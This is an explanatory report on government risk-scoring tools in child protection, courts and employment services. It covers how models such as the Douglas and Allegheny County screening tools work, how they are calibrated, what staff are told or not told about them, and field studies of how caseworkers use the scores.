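# What frontline staff are told about government risk-scoring models

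## Government risk scores, their users and what is hidden from them

A risk score is a number or category that a statistical model assigns to a person or case to estimate the chance of a stated future event. Governments use these scores to judge how likely it is that a child will have to leave home, a defendant will reoffend, or a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year. The model calculates the score from records that public agencies already hold. Frontline staff, the public employees who see a score and act on it, include hotline screeners, caseworkers, judges, probation and police officers, and job counselors. The score is usually advisory, and the employee makes the decision.

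Agencies use risk-scoring models in fields that include child welfare, criminal justice, public education, unemployment services and homeless services, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that many American counties, including most major metropolitan areas, now have one for child protection. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its score in August 2016 and still uses it, according to the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page of the county's Department of Human Services. In Sweden, the Public Employment Service's risk assessment and profiling come closest to fully automated official decisions, according to Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025). Some agencies have stopped using their scores. Sweden's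 social insurance agency had scored benefit applicants since 2013 and, as Computer Weekly reported, stopped using the model on parents claiming child support benefits while a regulator was inspecting it.

An employee can act on a score without knowing what event the model predicts, which data it uses or how often it is wrong. Following one score from the database to the decision makes it easier to judge how much that matters.

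### From records to a number

The Department of Human Services in Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, Colorado, receives reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, known as referrals. For each one, staff either "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator, or "screen out" the family and take no further action. In 2017 the county commissioned the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, to build a model to help staff choose. The resulting tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, went into use in February 2019. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers built it. When they scored old referrals, they found that the county had screened out over 40 percent of the children with the highest score and screened in 46 percent of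 those with the lowest.

The data came from two Colorado state systems, one for child welfare records and one for public benefits records. The developers assembled 221,519 rows, each representing one child on one referral in the Denver area or nearby Larimer County in 2015 and 2016. From these records they derived features, the individual data items a model uses as input, and dropped 41 relating to race, which left 460 candidates. Of these, 218 describe the family's participation in benefit programs, 155 its history with child welfare and juvenile justice, 51 the age and gender of the people involved, and 10 any active cases. The other 26 count the people on the current referral and record their roles. None of the features describes the current allegation, so a bruise reported by a teacher does not enter the score.

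The developers then had to choose a target, the event that the model learns to predict. They tried four, including a repeat referral after a screen-out, and settled on the child's removal from the home within 24 months if the county screens the referral in. This differs from what staff must decide, which is whether an allegation warrants a visit this week.

Training the model means finding a weight for each feature, that is, how strongly and in which direction the feature moves the score. The Douglas model is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability:

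*z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₆₀x₄₆₀*, and *p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Each *x* is a feature, each *w* its weight, and *p* the estimated chance of removal. The developers used a variant called the lasso, which chooses the weights that predict best while keeping the sum of their absolute sizes under a fixed limit. The limit shrinks many weights to exactly zero, which removes their features from the model, so the 460 candidate features are a poor guide to what drives a score. Nearly half of them concern benefits, for example, but *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the developers' finding that most of the predictive power of a sister tool in Larimer County comes from past contact with child protection.

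Even a plain weight takes some care to interpret, because its effect on the estimated chance depends on the child's other features. In an invented example, a recent placement adds 0.7 to *z*. This raises the estimated chance from about 5 percent to 9 percent for a child whose other features put *z* at −3, and from 50 percent to about 67 percent for a child whose other features put it at 0.

The main figure staff see is a score from 1 to 20, not *p*. The developers ranked the children in the Denver area data by estimated chance and divided the ranking into twenty equal bands, so the lowest 5 percent score 1 and the highest 5 percent score 20. The score is therefore a rank within the region. Douglas County families are at lower risk than their neighbors, so its staff see more low scores than high ones. If a referral names several children, it gets the highest score among them.

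The model calculates scores overnight, after the state system has matched the people on a new referral to their past records by name, date of birth and social security number. A missing birth date can make the match fail, and the model then scores the person on only part of their history. The next morning, a group of caseworkers and at least one supervisor reviews the referral and reaches a preliminary view before anyone opens the score. The screen shows the score on a dial, beside a chart of the predicted placement rate at every point of the scale. The group then makes the final decision, and neither a high nor a low score dictates it. In the recorded meetings, caseworkers discussed the score but not the predicted rate, and they rarely changed their minds. If they screen the family in, the investigator who visits does not learn the score, because the county feared it would interfere with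 clinical judgment.

### What a score of 20 means

When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of being placed outside the home within two years. A child with a score of 20, the highest the tool can give, had a 35 percent chance, so about 65 of every 100 children with that score were not placed in that time.

A risk model is well calibrated when the predicted chance at each score matches the share of people with that score for whom the event happens. If a score of 20 means a 35 percent chance of placement, then 65 of every 100 children with that score should stay out of placement when the model is working correctly. If 90 of them were placed, the model would be badly calibrated at that score. The danger is that a reader who sees 20 out of 20 will take it to mean near certainty. The same score can also mean different things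 in different counties. Larimer's tool has the same 1–20 scale and a very similar target, but there a 20 meant a 48 percent chance and a 15 meant only 14 percent.

Calibration differs from a model's ability to sort cases, which developers often report as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Larimer's model reached 0.76. A screener cannot work out from that figure what a score of 20 implies for a particular family.

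A threshold is the score that triggers a rule or a recommendation. Douglas County set none, but if it had ordered an investigation for every child who scored 20, 65 of every 100 children flagged would have been false alarms, cases in which the predicted event does not follow. Lowering the threshold catches more of the children who will enter placement, but a larger share of the children it adds are false alarms. At Larimer's figures, every 100 children added at a score of 15 would include 14 future placements and 86 false alarms. Raising the threshold misses more children. Vaithianathan and colleagues reviewed Denver area cases of severe, near-fatal or fatal harm and found that about 27 percent had scored 19 or 20 at a referral more than 60 days earlier. A threshold of 19 would have missed the rest.

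A "false alarm" here means only that the child was not removed from home. The child may still have suffered harm that nobody acted on, or an investigation may have brought help that made removal unnecessary. Removal is also a decision by officials, so a model that predicts it well may not predict injury equally well for everyone. In the developers' own checks, Black and Hispanic children had about the same removal rates as other children at each score, so by the usual test the model was calibrated across those groups. For deaths and near-deaths, children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a later case. Among Black children the ratio was only 1.4, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 3.87. The numbers are small and the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. The developers still advised telling call screeners that the link between score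 and severe harm varies between racial groups, because screeners could not work this out from the screen.

### Three ways the information fails to arrive

Douglas County's risk-score developers published their method. Elsewhere, staff may not learn how a score works because the vendor withholds that information from the agency, the agency withholds it from its employees, or nobody can explain the model in terms employees could use.

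Vendor secrecy is the most familiar case. A proprietary model is one whose owner, usually a private company, claims a legal right to keep its workings secret, so an agency that buys only the scores has nothing else to tell its staff. The best-known example is COMPAS, a reoffending score sold to American courts. In child protection, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare Technology supplied Rapid Safety Feedback to the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services. It scored children from 1 to 100 on their risk of death or serious injury. Gizmodo reported that because the algorithm was proprietary, neither caseworkers nor parents knew exactly which data points affected the score or how much each one counted.

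Illinois dropped the program in December 2017, after it had failed to flag children who later died. According to the Associated Press (2017), Eckerd Connects then conceded that its language had been confusing, because the score measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases of death and severe harm and was not a probability. Staff who took a score of 90 to mean a 90 percent chance had therefore misread it. Eckerd stood by the model and blamed errors in the data that the agency had sent. Caseworkers who could not see the inputs could not tell whether the model or the data had failed.

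In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the agency itself, not a company, withholds risk scores from some of its staff. University researchers built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool under contract, and the county has published its methodology. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that call screeners do not always see the score. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, they see the label "high-risk protocol" instead, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the default is to screen out. Supervisors may override either default and regularly do, but a screener who sees the low-risk label cannot tell whether the score is 2 or 12. Investigators and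 later caseworkers never see the score in any form.

The same document cites *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), in which the screeners interviewed did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. This is weaker evidence of withholding, because the county had trained its screeners and their ignorance could as easily reflect poor training as a decision not to tell them. The withholding in Larimer County is more deliberate. The full list of candidate features is public, but under an agreement between the county and the developers, nobody discloses which ones the lasso selected. Grimon and Mills write that workers there knew what kinds of data went in and what the model predicted, but received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

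The complexity of the model used by Sweden's Public Employment Service makes its results hard to explain. In 2020, as Berman reports in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, the agency launched a system to help decide which jobseekers to enroll in an employment support program. The system relies on a neural network, whose opacity *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* identifies as one of the gaps between the agency's ambitions and its practice. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate calculations, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of many others and can't be summarized by a single weight. Even with access to every file, counselors would learn little about why a particular jobseeker had been turned down.

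However, developers partly choose how complex a model is. In Douglas County they also tested XGBoost, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, and it sorted cases better than the lasso did. They chose the lasso because it was easier to deploy and interpret. But for someone with about twelve minutes per referral, the average in the Douglas meetings, a simple model is not clearly easier to understand than a complex one. A statistician can follow a sum of several dozen weighted items, but it is close to useless to a caseworker unless somebody has explained it in plain terms.

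### Other people who want to look inside

Calls for transparency often don't specify who should receive the information. Frontline staff need it before they decide a case, in a form relevant to that case, and they already have lawful access to the family's or jobseeker's file.

The person being scored needs information about the score later than staff do, and for a different purpose. Berman asks whether jobseekers in the Swedish system can understand the basis of a decision well enough to appeal it or take some other action. A warning that the model ignores recent events might help a counselor, but a jobseeker needs to know which recorded fact to dispute.

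The public has to decide whether the government should use the model at all, and on what terms. It usually relies on public records requests, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that freedom of information laws do not directly reach the private vendors of proprietary models. Auditors and regulators need the most access, sometimes including the code, weights and training data, because they have to test the model's behavior over thousands of cases. A screener with ten more referrals to get through could not use that material.

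A government can publish details of a risk-scoring model without its frontline staff learning how the model works. Allegheny County has posted its methodology, an ethical analysis and two outside evaluations online, yet one of the screeners who worked with the tool every day asked a visiting researcher to explain how it worked.

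## What a user needs to know, and the case for withholding it

A call screener or judge often knows something about a case that is missing from the model's data. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) calls such facts "unobservables" when they affect the outcome. They are a good reason to leave the decision with a person, but that person can use them only by knowing which facts the model lacks. The same paper notes that decision-makers in many settings have no clear idea which facts those are.

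### Counting a fact twice

Suppose a score implies a 20 percent risk that a child will enter placement within two years. Expressed as odds, that is 1 to 4, or one child placed for every four who are not. The screener then learns a fact that would triple the odds, for example that a violent former partner has moved back into the home. If the model has not used this fact, the new odds are

*1/4 × 3 = 3/4*, which is a risk of *3 / (3 + 4)*, or about 43 percent.

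If the model has used the fact, the 20 percent already reflects it and the estimate should stay at 20. Raising it to 43 would count the fact twice. If a screener can't tell whether the model has used the fact and thinks both cases equally likely, the best estimate is the average, 31 percent, which is about 11 points off either way.

The calculation assumes that, among children with the same score, the fact is three times as common in those who are later placed as in those who are not. This condition is hard to meet because facts about families tend to cluster. The model may have no record of the partner's return, for example, but earlier referrals about his violence may already have raised the score. If those referrals account for half of the effect, the remaining multiplier is √3, or about 1.7, and the right estimate is 30 percent. The model may also include a fact but give it too little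 weight, in which case some adjustment is still justified. A screener can therefore use a list of features to judge whether to adjust the estimate, but only roughly how far.

In Douglas County, the score never includes a teacher's report of a bruise, so a screener can give that report full weight. The score probably does already include the family's five earlier referrals, so a screener who finds them alarming should mostly not adjust the score because of them.

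Trained professionals do double-count evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The study measured accuracy by agreement with five senior radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI had not seen the history, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the history improved the average diagnosis, but seeing the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, only the second mistake can make assistance harmful, since a person who underweights good advice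 still gains from it. The radiologists almost certainly knew that the AI had read the same X-ray, so giving staff a list of a model's features may not by itself stop them from double-counting.

A group based mostly at MIT has worked out when double counting does harm. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, define the overlap, *λ*, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They show that when people ignore a large enough overlap, withholding an informative prediction can be the best policy. In a follow-up, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, give a formula for the worker's accuracy. Write *τ*ₕ for how informative the worker's evidence is and *τ*ₐ for the AI's. For a worker who simply adds the two together, the formula implies that the AI makes yes-or-no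 decisions worse whenever

*τ*ₐ < *τ*ₕ (2*λ* − 1).

When the AI's evidence overlaps 80 percent with the worker's, the AI lowers the worker's accuracy unless its evidence is at least 60 percent as informative as theirs. At 50 percent overlap or less, it never lowers accuracy. Even in the worst case, a worker who is right 84 percent of the time alone drops only to about 83 percent. Kong and colleagues analyzed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 points, although they gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data could not show clearly whether they noticed the overlap.

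The most direct evidence on telling people what a model uses comes from sales forecasting. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), people online predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's forecast in view. They tended to average the forecast with their own guess, using the same weight whether or not they knew something the algorithm did not, which raised their error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, participants learned which features the algorithm used but not how it worked, and their error fell by 25 percent. A third experiment steered participants to depart from the forecast only because of their private information, and error fell by 34 percent. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports that approach by proving, in simplified models, that asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's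 forecast for what it missed gives better predictions than asking for their own forecast. Predicting product demand is very different from child protection work, but the reasoning task is much the same, and the participants improved without seeing any weights or code.

### What to tell the user

The example shows that a user needs to know which features the model uses, because knowing them would change the decision. The user also needs to know anything else that would change it.

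| What the user needs | Decision it serves | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Target and time span | Whether the score bears on the question at hand | The developer's documentation |
| Features used and not used | Whether to adjust for a fact or leave the score alone | A list; weights only to judge how far to adjust |
| Freshness of the data | Whether a recent event counts as new information | Update dates from the agency's databases |
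| Error rates by score and group | How far to rely on the score for this person | Past scores matched with what happened |
| Thresholds | Whether a case is close enough to the line to seek an override | The agency's own rules |
| Conditions in which the model fails | Whether to set the score aside | Tests on the working model, sometimes with its code and training data |

Frontline staff don't need the code for any of this. Someone has to run the model to find the conditions in which it fails, or to recalculate a score after a caseworker spots a wrong record, but an analyst or outside tester can do that.

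Knowing what a score predicts matters most when one tool produces several scores. The Public Safety Assessment, which the nonprofit Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed for American courts, gives a judge one score for failing to appear in court, another for new crime, and a flag for new violent crime. The foundation disclosed the nine factors behind them, and *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) lists these factors. A judge worried only that the defendant will flee needs the first score and can ignore the others.

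A model's target can also be a stand-in for the event that staff care about. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support...* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) draws on interviews with 27 people who built or managed models for public agencies in five countries outside the United States. One modeler at a justice ministry was predicting conviction because nobody can observe offending directly. If police and courts are quicker to arrest and convict members of one group, those people get higher scores for the same behavior. A probation officer who takes the score as the risk of offending won't know to allow for this.

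Staff need to know when a score was calculated. If the system calculated it on Thursday, an arrest on Friday is new information, even though the model uses arrests. Staff also need to see the values that went into the score. Court employees enter the Public Safety Assessment's factors by hand, and Faddoul and colleagues report that an error in this step led to a low-risk rating for a San Francisco defendant who was released and committed a murder. A judge who saw the entries on the same page as the criminal record might have noticed the error.

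Developers often report error rates in a form that hides them. A police modeler told Veale and colleagues that a model for predicting car accidents seemed to have 100 percent accuracy, because hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash. A model that never predicted a crash would have scored even higher. When the police model did predict a crash, it was right about 20 percent of the time. The modeler found that people understood "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow", and a call screener could use a statement like that too. Agencies should also break the figures down by group, in case the same score means a different risk for different groups.

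Staff who know the threshold can judge how much a small correction could matter. Correcting a wrong date of birth may change the outcome for a jobseeker just below the cutoff and make no difference to one far below it.

Failure conditions are harder to list in advance, but modelers often know of some. One police force described in the same interviews had very few recorded cases of human trafficking until a tip led its officers to investigate car washes. After that, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes. An officer who knew this would not take a low score for a nail salon as reassurance. In another city, police patrolled where a model predicted crime, the crime moved elsewhere, and the predictions failed within weeks. The project team began reviewing the model every two or three weeks and added data on where the police had been.

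### The case for withholding

Agencies have reasons to keep some of this from staff. The most obvious is that staff might game the model by entering or shaping data to get the score they want. A caseworker who is convinced that a child is in danger, and who knows which checkbox lifts the score over the threshold, has a strong motive to check it. A tax agency described by Veale and colleagues told its auditors the target, such as bankruptcy within six months, and the population, such as businesses with minor problems. It withheld the risk indicators in case auditors investigated according to those instead of the model's results. The agency could test the model for bias but had no such test for auditors' own judgments based on the indicators. Another agency feared that publishing the weights would make them less useful. Models can be fragile even when nobody is trying to game them. One mother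 called the police whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., and a missing-persons model treated 10 p.m. as the hour when children go missing until the modeler removed her calls.

The interviewers recorded these fears but did not measure any gaming. Some public bodies already publish their weights. The danger also depends on the feature. A defendant can't change his age, and a clerk who invents a conviction leaves a false record that others can check, but nobody can easily check a caseworker's rating of how cooperative a parent was. The risk of gaming is therefore a good reason to withhold exact weights and thresholds for items that staff enter on their own judgment. It is a weaker reason to withhold a plain list of features, and no reason to withhold the target, the age of the data or the error rates. The tax agency's policy also has a drawback, because an auditor who notices something odd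 in a company's accounts cannot tell whether the model has already counted it.

Trade secrecy is a different kind of reason for withholding information, because the vendor is the one withholding it. A company may spend years finding which records predict an event and how to weigh them. If every agency shares the results with hundreds of employees, a competitor will soon have them, and companies that can't protect such work may stop doing it. The law, at least in the United States, gives considerable protection to what the vendor created, mainly the code, the weights and perhaps the selection of features. But the agency usually supplies the case records, sets the thresholds and learns what later happened to the people scored, so it can calculate error rates without access to the code or weights. The target, meaning the outcome the model predicts, is part of what the agency is paying for. Features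 are harder to settle, though a vendor could disclose the categories of data it uses and keep the exact variables secret. The trade secrecy argument does not apply to a tool that a public agency built or fully owns.

Information overload is a more practical concern. A screener with twelve minutes per referral cannot read 460 features, and may miss the one that matters in a long display. A model could instead pick out a few features for each case. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes this approach and finds that people also draw conclusions from the fact that a feature was chosen. The best selection rules for users who reason that way may confuse users who don't.

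Most of what staff need to know is the same for every case. The outcome the model predicts, the main kinds of data it uses, its error rates and its known failures would fit on one page, which a screener could learn in training and look up when necessary. The case screen only has to show how old and how accurate the data are, and perhaps mark each fact that the score already includes. The risk of overloading staff with information is a reason to keep weights and long feature lists off the screen, but it is a weak reason to withhold the one-page sheet.

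One argument for withholding a score is that it can anchor the judgment of staff who handle the case later. An investigator who knows that a family scored 20 out of 20 may see neglect in an ordinary untidy kitchen. In their ethics review, included in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill recommended giving scores only to trained staff who need them and teaching those staff to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The argument is stronger because the score can be counted twice. If the investigator has seen the score, it has probably influenced the report, so a supervisor who reads the two together counts the model's evidence twice. When the model predicts removal from the home, the score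 may even help cause the removal.

This seems to be the best reason for withholding, but it is a reason to withhold the score itself, from certain people at certain times. A screener who has already seen the score gains nothing from not knowing what it means. When one person must use both sources, an agency can ask for a preliminary judgment before showing the score, as Douglas County does.

Disclosure may also give staff false confidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which the explanations had no connection with how the algorithm worked. In another, people who could see a model's workings were worse at detecting its errors. If explanations affect caseworkers in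 the same way, adding three plausible reasons to a wrong score makes the error harder to catch.

That is a serious problem for explanations of individual scores and for displays of weights. It seems less serious for facts about a model's limits, such as "65 of every 100 children with this score are not placed." Faddoul and colleagues propose attaching an error rate to every prediction and leaving the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high, partly to make judges more critical of recommendations to detain. They did not report a trial of this proposal. An error rate can also mislead, as the car accident model shows.

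### Green's objection to human oversight

The argument so far depends on better-informed staff making better use of a score. Green doubts that people can do this reliably and thinks governments do harm by pretending they can. He collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful", but they suggest that staff must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider other relevant information.

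Green argues that the evidence is against all three approaches. Agencies can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone approve the algorithm's output without scrutiny. People with discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and understanding the algorithms has not made them better at choosing when to do so. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the errors, which is harder than making the original prediction.

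Green's second criticism is that these policies legitimize flawed tools. An agency can answer a complaint about a bad model by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give them the system. Green would object in such a case even if oversight were perfect, because a tool that violates people's rights would become harder to oppose if it made fewer mistakes.

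He would shift the burden to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show in writing that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. It would have to run experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm's use. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion, people would make it without the algorithm unless rigorous research showed that it helped them.

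One reply is that staff make mistakes without the tool too. Dare and Gambrill argued in 2017 that screeners were already making these decisions, with their own errors and biases, and that a fair test compares a tool with what it replaces. In its response, Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed and called the tool more accurate than existing decisions. This answers people who object to any error, but not Green, who accepts that algorithms often predict better than staff. He asks whether staff decide better with the score than without it, which the model's accuracy alone cannot show.

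A better reply starts from the information an overseer has and the model lacks. The overseer only needs to know when a particular case contains something the model missed, and does not have to predict better than the model across all cases. The clinical history helped the radiologists, and Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced error by telling people which features the algorithm had used. Green's summary of the research on overrides does not separate studies in which people had extra information from those in which they had only the model's data and so could add little. He also cites an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he says it is an open question how much training and better design could improve oversight.

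Other recent evidence supports his view. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) find that the best arrangement automates cases where the AI is confident and leaves uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the predictions added almost nothing. The radiology study likewise concludes that most cases should go to either the AI or the radiologist, and few to a radiologist using the AI, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own correctly. Green would reject automation for removing a child or detaining a defendant because these decisions need individual judgment. Agencies could then either drop the score or help staff use it better, and the second option requires evidence from their own staff.

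His point about blame holds even if staff can be taught to oversee a model. An agency can't fairly hold employees responsible for failing to correct a score if they don't know what it leaves out. Once the agency gives them the one-page sheet, it has a better case for blaming them, even when a vendor or manager made the mistake.

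## Field studies of child protection staff

Two research teams have watched child protection staff work with a risk score, one in Allegheny County and one in Douglas County. Both tools are publicly documented, so vendor secrecy did not prevent them from being explained to staff. Staff in both counties still misunderstood what went into the score.

### Allegheny County: a published method and uninformed staff

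Kawakami and colleagues visited Allegheny County's call-screening office twice within two weeks, when the tool had been in use for about five years. They spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They sat with screeners through 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation that used the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it. They therefore saw the score used in 21 decisions, and the rest of their evidence about its use is what staff told them.

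The staff remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and read the result. Few remembered being told which features the tool used or how it weighted them. It showed them only a number or a message requiring them to screen the referral in or out.

According to Kawakami's team, the county deliberately told screeners little about the tool because its designers and administrators feared that screeners would game it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services mentions the staff's training in its 2024 research summary, but not that fear. Both accounts can be true, since a county can teach people to operate a tool and decide not to explain how it works. But withholding the explanation was odd, because the published methodology was detailed enough for outsiders to check whether individual features raised or lowered the score, and any screener could have read it.

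Staff taught themselves about the score. Before running it, screeners informally bet on the result based on the family's history, and they were often close. They worked within earshot of one another and discussed puzzling scores, such as a 19 on a mild allegation, although the protocol assigned each referral to one screener and one supervisor.

Screeners also tested how much one relative contributed to the score by leaving that person out, running the score, then putting the person back and running it again. This is sensible but crude, because leaving out a father removes his whole file, and the test can't show whether his arrests, his treatment records or simply the extra name changed the score. Staff could vary little else, because the tool read the saved referral and a false entry would have made the official record inaccurate.

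Some scores baffled staff. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the data. A screener, who compared using the tool to religious faith, told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score. The screener then reran an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse, and the score rose.

Kawakami and colleagues checked these homemade theories against the developers' published description of the model.

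| Subject | What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Type of allegation | Some thought it had little or no effect; others knew that it counted | Used broad categories of current and past allegations from 2018 |
| Welfare records | Receiving public assistance raised the score | Stopped using these records in November 2018 |
| People on the referral | More people meant a higher score | Gave positive weights to the numbers of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but a negative weight to the number of children |
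| Behavioral health records | More treatment meant a higher score | Gave a small positive weight to substance abuse and a small negative one to neurotic disorders |
| Earlier referrals | More referrals meant a higher score | Gave them a positive weight |
| Age of the child | Younger children scored higher | Gave more weight to infants, toddlers and preschoolers than to teenagers |

The staff had the general direction right more often than not, which makes their mistakes easy to miss. Their mistake about public assistance could affect decisions. A supervisor argued that public assistance and a criminal record could raise a family's score when the child was in no danger. The model did use some criminal history, but it no longer used public assistance, so anyone who discounts a high score because the family receives it makes the estimate worse.

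The mistake about children is less clear-cut. A negative weight means that if two families have otherwise identical records, the one with more children scores lower. But larger families tend to have more records, so staff may have been right to notice that their referrals score high, and mistaken only in thinking that the number of children itself raises the score.

Secrecy did not fully prevent gaming either. One participant, who correctly believed that the allegation type affected the score, tried not "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that might raise the score unfairly. This is only one admission, but staff enter allegations on their own judgment, so the county's fear had some basis. The participant had also guessed enough about the model to shade the data, while coworkers still lacked basic facts that would have helped them interpret a score. Kawakami and colleagues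 doubt that the policy achieved its purpose, and on this evidence they seem right.

Staff decisions were better justified when they drew on facts that the model lacked. In one case, the score was high mainly because of the father's records, but staff overrode it because the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff screened the family in because the caller had described worrying behavior by a visiting relative who was not in the data. Staff also discounted long strings of referrals when separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. The researchers suggest that such cross-checking explains how staff overrode many wrong scores during an early calculation error.

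### A two-year prediction and an immediate decision

The Allegheny model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, but screeners and supervisors said they were deciding whether the child was safe now. One supervisor gave the example of a truant 16-year-old whose family has a long history with public services. The score may be high and accurate, but missing school does not put the teenager in immediate danger.

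Kawakami and colleagues found reasons for this disagreement beyond the lack of trust in the tool that county administrators had tended to blame. Some staff thought a long-range forecast should not be used in deciding whether to investigate. Others accepted that it could complement their own focus on immediate danger, as the designers intended, but did not know how to combine the two. One screener objected that the county's involvement itself raises the chance of removal, because nobody else can remove a child.

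On its current public page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the tool's score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In its 2024 summary, it says the tool predicts court-ordered removal over serious safety problems. The two outcomes overlap, but many children who are harmed stay at home. A screener who relied on the public page would think a high score predicts injury.

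All four supervisors and several screeners said they relied on the score when they were unsure, or in one case when they were in a hurry. One screener found it useful for reports of a dirty house, where a real risk was hard to separate from a personal reaction to how other people live. Staff found scores from about 10 to 14 least helpful. They complained that nothing on the screen explained these scores, and they generally disregarded them.

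### The pressure to agree

The Allegheny score is officially meant only to support a human decision, but several staff members admitted that they sometimes followed it against their own judgment. They said an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in certain months.

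An override also required a written explanation. The designers wanted this step to make staff stop and think, and to collect reports of bad scores. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When replies did come, they tended to explain why the score had been right, and some staff stopped sending feedback.

This makes agreement with the score hard to interpret. A supervisor who accepts a score of 19 may trust it, or may want to avoid the paperwork and an awkward meeting. Staff also did not always describe their own behavior accurately. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. While being observed, the same screener switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, explaining "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the mandatory level.

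The Allegheny County Department of Human Services hides the score from investigators to keep it from influencing their findings, but this can make it hard for supervisors to explain their decisions. One supervisor described complaints from caseworkers who had to investigate families screened in only because of the score, which the caseworkers were not allowed to see. An investigator who receives a thin allegation may also guess that the family was screened in because of a high score, so the policy may not conceal that the model rated the family as high risk.

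### What the county has changed since

In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services set out four tasks in response to this and other research. It would build a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool, and tell screeners when their overrides tended to improve decisions and when they made them worse. It would also change how the screen presents risk, perhaps by showing several scores for different outcomes, and evaluate the tool's effect on child safety.

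The training module addresses the main complaint. The feedback on overrides may matter more, because the staff interviewed knew that someone was counting their overrides but didn't know whether those decisions had turned out well. However, all four were only plans. The county's current page on the tool doesn't mention staff training, and no public document appears to confirm that the module, the feedback or the new display has reached the call-screening office.

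### Douglas County: trained staff and unread manuals

Every caseworker on Douglas County's screening teams had to attend a three-hour training session. The trainers explained that the score was based on past child welfare referrals and public benefits records, did not reflect the current referral and did not dictate a decision. Deliberate withholding of information therefore does not explain the confusion there.

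Eiermann and colleagues studied team meetings held soon after the county introduced the tool. The county videotaped 52 meetings as part of a randomized trial, but 11 recordings did not save properly, which left 41 transcripts covering 207 referrals. The transcripts have an advantage over the Allegheny interviews because they record what people said while deciding, while the interviews depend on what people remembered and chose to report afterward.

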